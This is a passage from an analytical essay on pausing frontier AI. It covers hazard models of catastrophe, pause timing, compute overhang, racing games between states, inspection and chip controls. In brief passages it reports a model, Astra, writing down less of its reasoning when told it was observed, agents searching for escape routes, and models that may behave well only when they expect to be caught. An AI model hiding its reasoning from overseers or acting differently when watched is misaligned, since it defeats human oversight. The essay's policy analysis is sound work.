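Here h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of ability, v is the speed at which ability grows, and S is the amount of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger. He applies this to the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, which begins with AI that fully automates programming. If safety research achieves nothing, the project's minimum compute shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 21-month version of its rule against using new models for AI research raises the chance by 16.8 points.

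A pause helps only if safety research works, with one exception. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. The first model is not very dangerous to hold, and the company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later spends less time with the dangerous models. But Gan assumes that moving through a step twice as fast only doubles the hazard per month. If rushing made each step more dangerous, the faster development after the pause could cancel this benefit. This is the usual worry about overhang, the unused chips and methods that pile up during a pause.

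### From 75% to 8%

A hazard is a rate, so it can be greater than 1. At the end of Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard is 1.20 a month. If it stayed at that level for one month, the probability of catastrophe in that month would be 1 − e^(−1.20), or about 70%. Over all 18 months, the hazards add up to 1.386, so the total probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1.386), or 75%. Three quarters of this danger comes in the last three months.

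In the rule Gan studies most closely, a company first spends a year using all its compute for safety research. It then follows its original development path, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth of the total for capability research instead of half, and all the rest goes to safety. Gan reports an 8% chance of catastrophe under this rule, against 75% at full speed. But the two figures assume different values for the productivity of safety research. A fair comparison uses the same value on both sides:

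| Productivity of safety research | Full speed | A year of safety research first |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main value | 75% | 2% |
| 69% of that value | About 88% | 8% |

Gan's equations give the 88% if each model's danger stays the same and research produces less protection. Gan includes this level of research productivity because it is the lowest at which the rule keeps the monthly hazard below his limit.

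Like Gan's other figures, these rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on measurements. Gan also mentions estimates well below 75%, including a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 25% and surveys in which the typical AI researcher gave 5 to 10%. His main value for the productivity of safety research comes from another of the project's guesses, that regulation could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. He treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive the research must be to achieve that reduction. The large benefit of a pause is therefore partly an assumption of the scenario, so it is not evidence that pauses work.

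The rule would also leave customers without service for 30 months, a loss of 13% of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least Gan's main value, a 7.5-month learning period would be enough to keep within the limit, and customers would lose only 4.1%. But the chance of catastrophe would then be 8% instead of 2%.

### Pausing early or late

Bostrom wants most of the waiting to happen after a company has built AGI, but in Gan's main scenario a one-year pause works best at the very start. Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its lessons still apply to stronger models. Under these assumptions, an early pause protects every later step and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

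Gan also tries assumptions closer to Bostrom's. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario, and half of the early lessons stop applying, the best time to pause is a little over nine months in. The risk is then 27%, only three percentage points below the 30% for a pause at the start. The difference between 15% and 27% comes mostly from how many of the early lessons still apply.

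Waiting too long to pause can be worse. In the main scenario, an extra month of safety work at the usual level stops being worthwhile just before month 16 of 18. By then the model is so dangerous to hold, and so little development remains, that the month adds more danger than the new knowledge removes. Anyone planning to pause just before the end would need to know almost exactly when the end will come. Bostrom's advice to hurry now and pause later is therefore safe only if the finished system is fairly safe to hold and its developers can tell when it is finished.

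### What decides the answer

The four approaches measure different costs, so their results cannot be averaged into one recommended delay.

| Approach | What waiting costs | What waiting gains | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | More years exposed to other catastrophes | A safer launch | The background hazard compared with the rate of safety progress |
| Bostrom | The deaths of people now alive | A safer launch, with time to test | Whether future generations count, and how far AI would extend life |
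| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Delayed benefits | Information about the danger | Whether people can survive a small trial and learn from it |
| Gan | More months with existing models, and lost services | Safety knowledge | The productivity of safety research, and how well its lessons carry over |

Bostrom, Koh and Sanguanmoo, and Gan agree that time is valuable mainly for what people do or learn with it. Their models give little support to a pause of fixed length. Bostrom's best plan depends on test results, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap changes with the evidence. In Gan's scenario, a rule that slows development just enough to keep the monthly hazard within his limit causes a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Nobody can therefore use these equations to justify a pause of six months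 or ten years without first estimating how fast safety research progresses.

Better evidence could settle some of this. Researchers could test whether a safety method developed on one model still works on the next, which would show how quickly safety findings become outdated. Measuring how much a month of research lowers the chance of catastrophe is harder, because the catastrophe has never happened. No experiment can decide whether people not yet born should count, and that choice alone changed the best launch date in the earlier example by 22 years.

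## Would the time be used, and would the pause hold?

In the timing models, a pause helps mainly if safety research advances while AI capabilities stand still. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked supporters of a pause, "Pause to do what?" Even if they had a good answer, the danger could return in full when the pause ended, a rival could continue development in the meantime, or enforcement could be more burdensome than people will accept.

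### Safety research without new models

Nora Belrose and others had raised a similar doubt in 2023, during *AI Pause Debate Week* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They claimed that safety research needs frontier models. Researchers learn by trying a method on a model, seeing where it fails and improving it. If the models never change, researchers may run out of new failures and may perfect methods for a kind of system that nobody will build again.

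This objection is weaker because researchers don't understand the models they already have. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra began writing down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Researchers can investigate why Astra does this, and how it recognises tests, without anyone training a successor.

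Some research would go better if the models stayed the same. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz describes a new claim that most neurons, the small units that make up a network, each have a single meaning that people can identify. If this is right, researchers could label them one by one. He thought the first reactions were exaggerated but that the finding makes the problem look substantially easier. Labelling a large network takes time, and a company that replaces its model every few months may make the labels obsolete before researchers finish.

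Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants companies to spend a pause making their models more reliable and secure. They would close jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to give forbidden answers) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

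AI systems can do part of this work, as OpenAI's agents did when they looked for escape routes during the company's September pause. That worked without a stronger model because it was easy to check whether an agent had reached the internet. Automated research will help least where nobody can check the answer, for example on whether a model behaves well only because it expects misbehavior to be caught.

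Belrose and the others are right that during a pause, nobody can study failures that appear only in more capable systems. This matters more the longer the pause lasts, because researchers will have fewer problems left to work through in existing models.

A slowdown could also free computing power for safety. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want auditors to verify how AI companies divide up their compute. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 4% on other research, which includes safety. After a shift toward customers and safety, capability research gets 19% and other research gets 11%. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute they get. On that assumption, raising safety's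 share from 4% to 11% would speed up learning by only about a third.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it mainly to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

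An early pause might also waste public support. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, has the subtitle "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." The faster AI improves, the less time there is to wait for people to understand. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance.

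The safety researcher Paul Christiano is more worried about the coming year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within that time, unless development slows. He would stop work on better training methods at the frontier until security and alignment are ready. If he is right, there may not be enough time to wait for wider understanding.

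### What piles up during a pause

A pause on training does not by itself stop factories from making chips. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run doubles every six months, and today's largest run uses 1 unit. Governments then pause frontier training for a year:

| Months from now | No pause | One-year pause, chips keep accumulating | One-year pause, number of chips frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
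| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | No run | No run |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

If chips keep accumulating, developers jump from 1 unit to 4 on the day the pause ends, without testing a model at 2. From then on, training runs are as large as they would have been without a pause. This jump is the overhang, and better methods add to it. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the first run after the pause is equivalent to 12 units with today's methods. The year of safety research is still a gain, but developers lose the warnings they would have had from smaller steps.

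The jump would probably be smaller in practice. Companies that could not train would have less reason to buy chips, and the chips they did buy would be in use serving customers when the pause ended. Some of the best methods also come from frontier training, so a pause would delay them.

A reader commenting at AI Impacts explained why overhang may still matter more for AI than for most technologies. Progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates during a halt. But progress in AI may depend mostly on compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

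Governments could halt chip production during the pause, as in the last column, or let chips accumulate and allow training runs to grow only at the old rate afterwards, which gives the same figures. The second option needs no control over factories, but someone has to keep enforcing the limit when companies own four times as many chips and are impatient to use them.

Methods are harder to limit than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors check training runs on monitored chips for new methods and check training data for forbidden improvements. It concedes that this cannot rule out progress in secret data centres.

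### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Companies have the same problem with rivals that countries do. 80,000 Hours points to a rule OpenAI adopted in 2025 that lets the company lower its safety standards if a rival releases a high-risk system that doesn't meet them. A national law can bind every company in a country, but no higher authority can bind the United States and China in the same way.

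In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when two selfish states would stop anyway. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

In their game, each state either pauses or races toward superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states get −C. If C is 3, this catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

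If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so with W = 1 pausing is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises to about 82%, and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). When C is below about 1.6, racing is worth more than 0.5, so both states race.

When C is above 1.6, each state prefers to pause if the other does. But a state that pauses while its rival races has only an 18% chance of winning and still suffers if the rival loses control. A state will pause regardless of what its rival does only if C is above about 8.9.

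The general conditions are:

pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] · (1 − e^(−B)) · q − 1

pause even if the rival races: C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] · (e^B − 1) · q − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and q is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. B is the benefit of racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The more uncertainty there is, the less a sprint improves a state's chances. With σ at 0.1 except where noted, the formulas give these results:

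| Situation | Both race if C is below | What happens in between | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | 1.6 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 8.9 |
| Equal states, loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | The same | 5.9 |
| Equal states, σ twice as large | 0.8 | The same | 2.2 |
| Winner takes all, leader has a 90% chance of winning | 1.0 | The leader pauses and the follower races | 3.7 |

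A clear lead can help or hinder a pause, depending on C. When C is 5, a confident leader pauses regardless and the follower then pauses too, whereas equal states would have to trust each other to pause. When C is 2, equal states could agree to pause, but a follower that is far behind would race.

The game overstates the benefits of pausing. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence without any risk, so "pause" means something like perfectly careful development. In a real moratorium, nobody would gain the benefits of superintelligence for years, and some danger would remain afterwards.

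Roussel and colleagues also argue that C is rising, citing open letters, polls, safety summits and new government institutes. But the game depends on what governments believe about C and W, and the American president's refusal to slow down suggests that he thinks C is low or W is high. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, and claim only that a self-interested moratorium may be closer than people assume.

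### How long a leader can wait alone

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an explainer for the general public, holds that a slowdown by one country doesn't work. ChinaTalk is more hopeful. It compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and so meets less wind. They train on the outputs of American models, use efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and pick up ideas from published research. If the Americans slow down, there is less to copy. Each further step in capability also takes several times as much compute as the last, so companies that gave up a large share of their compute would lose less ground than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

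Gan puts the copying into an equation. Each month the follower gains a from its own research and closes a share δ of the remaining gap, G, by copying. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG₀/a)

Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeping pace with the leader, and copying at first adds 3.9 times as much to its progress as its own research does. Copying then closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month, and if the leader stops, the follower catches up in about 12 months (T). This is twice the leader's lead because the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks.

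Gan takes the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement, though, and works backwards from it to infer how much the follower must be copying. A follower that kept pace by its own research alone would catch up in six months, which is also Scher and colleagues' estimate for the nearest Chinese company.

The type of slowdown also matters. In Gan's scenario, the world faces an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. A monthly limit on the leader's risk lowers the risk the leader alone creates from 75% to 65%, but raises the world's risk to 97%. The limit slows the leader most near the end, when the models are most dangerous, which lets a less careful follower catch up. A 12-month pause lowers the world's risk to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both countries do.

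A joint pause can last longer, and after 24 months the risk is 7%. But that figure assumes the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. If the second country continues to the end, the risk is 79%.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

The agreement gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts, even if both countries stop and the gap between their models stays the same. Their compute keeps growing, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it cheats after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret project would be in time if it started on the first day, but too late if it started a year into the pause.

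Inspections can deter cheating even if they don't catch every case. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to a country, successful cheating 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching cheating in time, and the other country then resumes the race, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so the country gains nothing by it. But if it cheats anyway, it has a 68% chance of success, which is a large risk for the other country to accept if success means control of superintelligence.

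As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster and the cost rises. In the example, after 18.9 months the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Four changes move that date:

| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It cannot start |
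| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |

Gan chose the national payoffs for illustration, so none of these months is a forecast. When he replaces the game's mild risks with the scenario's much higher ones, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, racing is so dangerous that a leading country that discovered cheating would rather stay paused, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating.

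The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. An inspection system that is good enough in the first year may be too slow in the third, unless compute also stops growing. The assumed gap in compute between the countries also helps the agreement. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original cost of inspections no agreement could start.

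### Chips that run models but cannot train them

The chip proposal of October 2026 would directly limit the growth of compute for training. Training repeatedly changes the numbers in a model, while inference only uses them. Holliday explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations training needs and specialise in those inference needs. Manufacturers could also configure it to run only models that had passed safety standards.

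In the most rigid version, the factory builds the model's numbers into the chip. Such chips already exist. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* reports that they run a model faster and with less energy, but that analysts doubt many businesses will want them. A customer who needs another model has to buy another chip, and the chip becomes obsolete when its model does. The researchers behind the proposal answer in Mint that the rapid turnover of frontier models limits the appeal of such chips, and that a pause would end that turnover.

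Governments could control the production of advanced chips because so few companies can make them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* adds that the Dutch government already requires export permits for the machines and that they have remote kill switches. According to Fithian, China can build the second-best type of machine but still needs parts from abroad.

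The chips that companies already own are a harder problem. Governments would have to register most of them and check that nobody was using them for training while inference-only chips replaced them. Fithian expects registration to work because businesses record such expensive equipment for tax purposes. He admits that the tools for checking how chips are used still need development, but thinks the size of a frontier training run makes up for this. Training Astra took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months, and by his account all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

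Better training methods would erode that advantage. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a developer could match Astra with about 11,000 chips after two years, 400 after five years, and two after ten years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, though, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

To limit the economic cost of a pause, the proposal would let people keep using approved AI models, on the grounds that running them brings economic benefits without further training. Researchers might also keep some training chips for declared, open work in internationally governed "scientific preserves". The Mint article gives no figure for what investors would lose or what better models would have been worth. According to ChinaTalk, American companies would lose revenue in a slowdown, though not necessarily to Chinese companies.

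The proposal also does little about models that are already dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once such models exist, governments have to restrict inference, and limits on training matter less. Chips that run only approved models would help, but only once they had replaced existing chips. Until then, inspectors would have a much harder job, because inference needs relatively few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that they would have to monitor almost every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody was using a capable model for forbidden research.

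The essay *AI breakout time* uses the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent for an enforceable pause. Breakout time is how long a country would need to reach the forbidden goal if it stopped complying, and a deal can limit equipment so that this time stays long enough for others to respond. The essay says the Iran deal collapsed for political reasons largely unrelated to this design. A ten-year AI pause would also face political changes in both countries. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, and that it could change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure.

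### How much surveillance a training ban needs

At a conference in New York on 18 November 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He used to favour narrow technical rules, but said the companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin reports.

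How far this is true depends on the smallest training run that governments need to prevent. Inspecting a few dozen huge data centres is closer to inspecting nuclear plants than to watching citizens. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would already go much further, covering anyone with more than 16 top-end chips. If methods improved until ordinary devices could train dangerous models, governments would have to control those devices too. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested that, as that point approached, the chips in phones and laptops would be modified so that they could not train AI. One reader replied that this was the frightening part, because the government would then decide what people could do on their own computers.

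Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a pause of a year or two but strong against the indefinite pause Hendrycks wants. Chip controls and limits on research into better methods could delay when governments need to inspect small computers. But limits on research would also involve surveillance, since inspectors would be watching what scientists study and publish.

Countries may also refuse inspections for security reasons. An inspector who can see enough to confirm that a data centre isn't training a frontier model may also see military or commercial secrets. Gan cites this as a reason arms control is rare, but his model counts only the money spent on monitoring. His dates are too optimistic if either government values secrecy highly.

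### Who gains from standing still

The companies that lead when a pause begins might keep their lead until it ends. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Ben Thompson (2026), who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, accepts that calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI may be sincere, but argues that a slowdown would also give the leading laboratories a strategic advantage. That advantage is a reason to examine the rules the laboratories propose, though it doesn't make their warnings false.

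The chip proposal would make this problem worse. If new chips run only approved models and nobody can train another, a company without an approved model cannot enter the market. The proposal's supporters concede in Mint that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments stop them from exploiting their position. Governments could limit prices or make the developers license their models to competitors, but they would then be regulating a monopoly they had created.

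A limit on the size of training runs, like the one in the 2023 letter, would instead let companies below the limit keep training until they reached it while the leaders waited, so the leaders would gradually lose their advantage. But more companies would have frontier models when the pause ended, and each would be ready to train larger ones.
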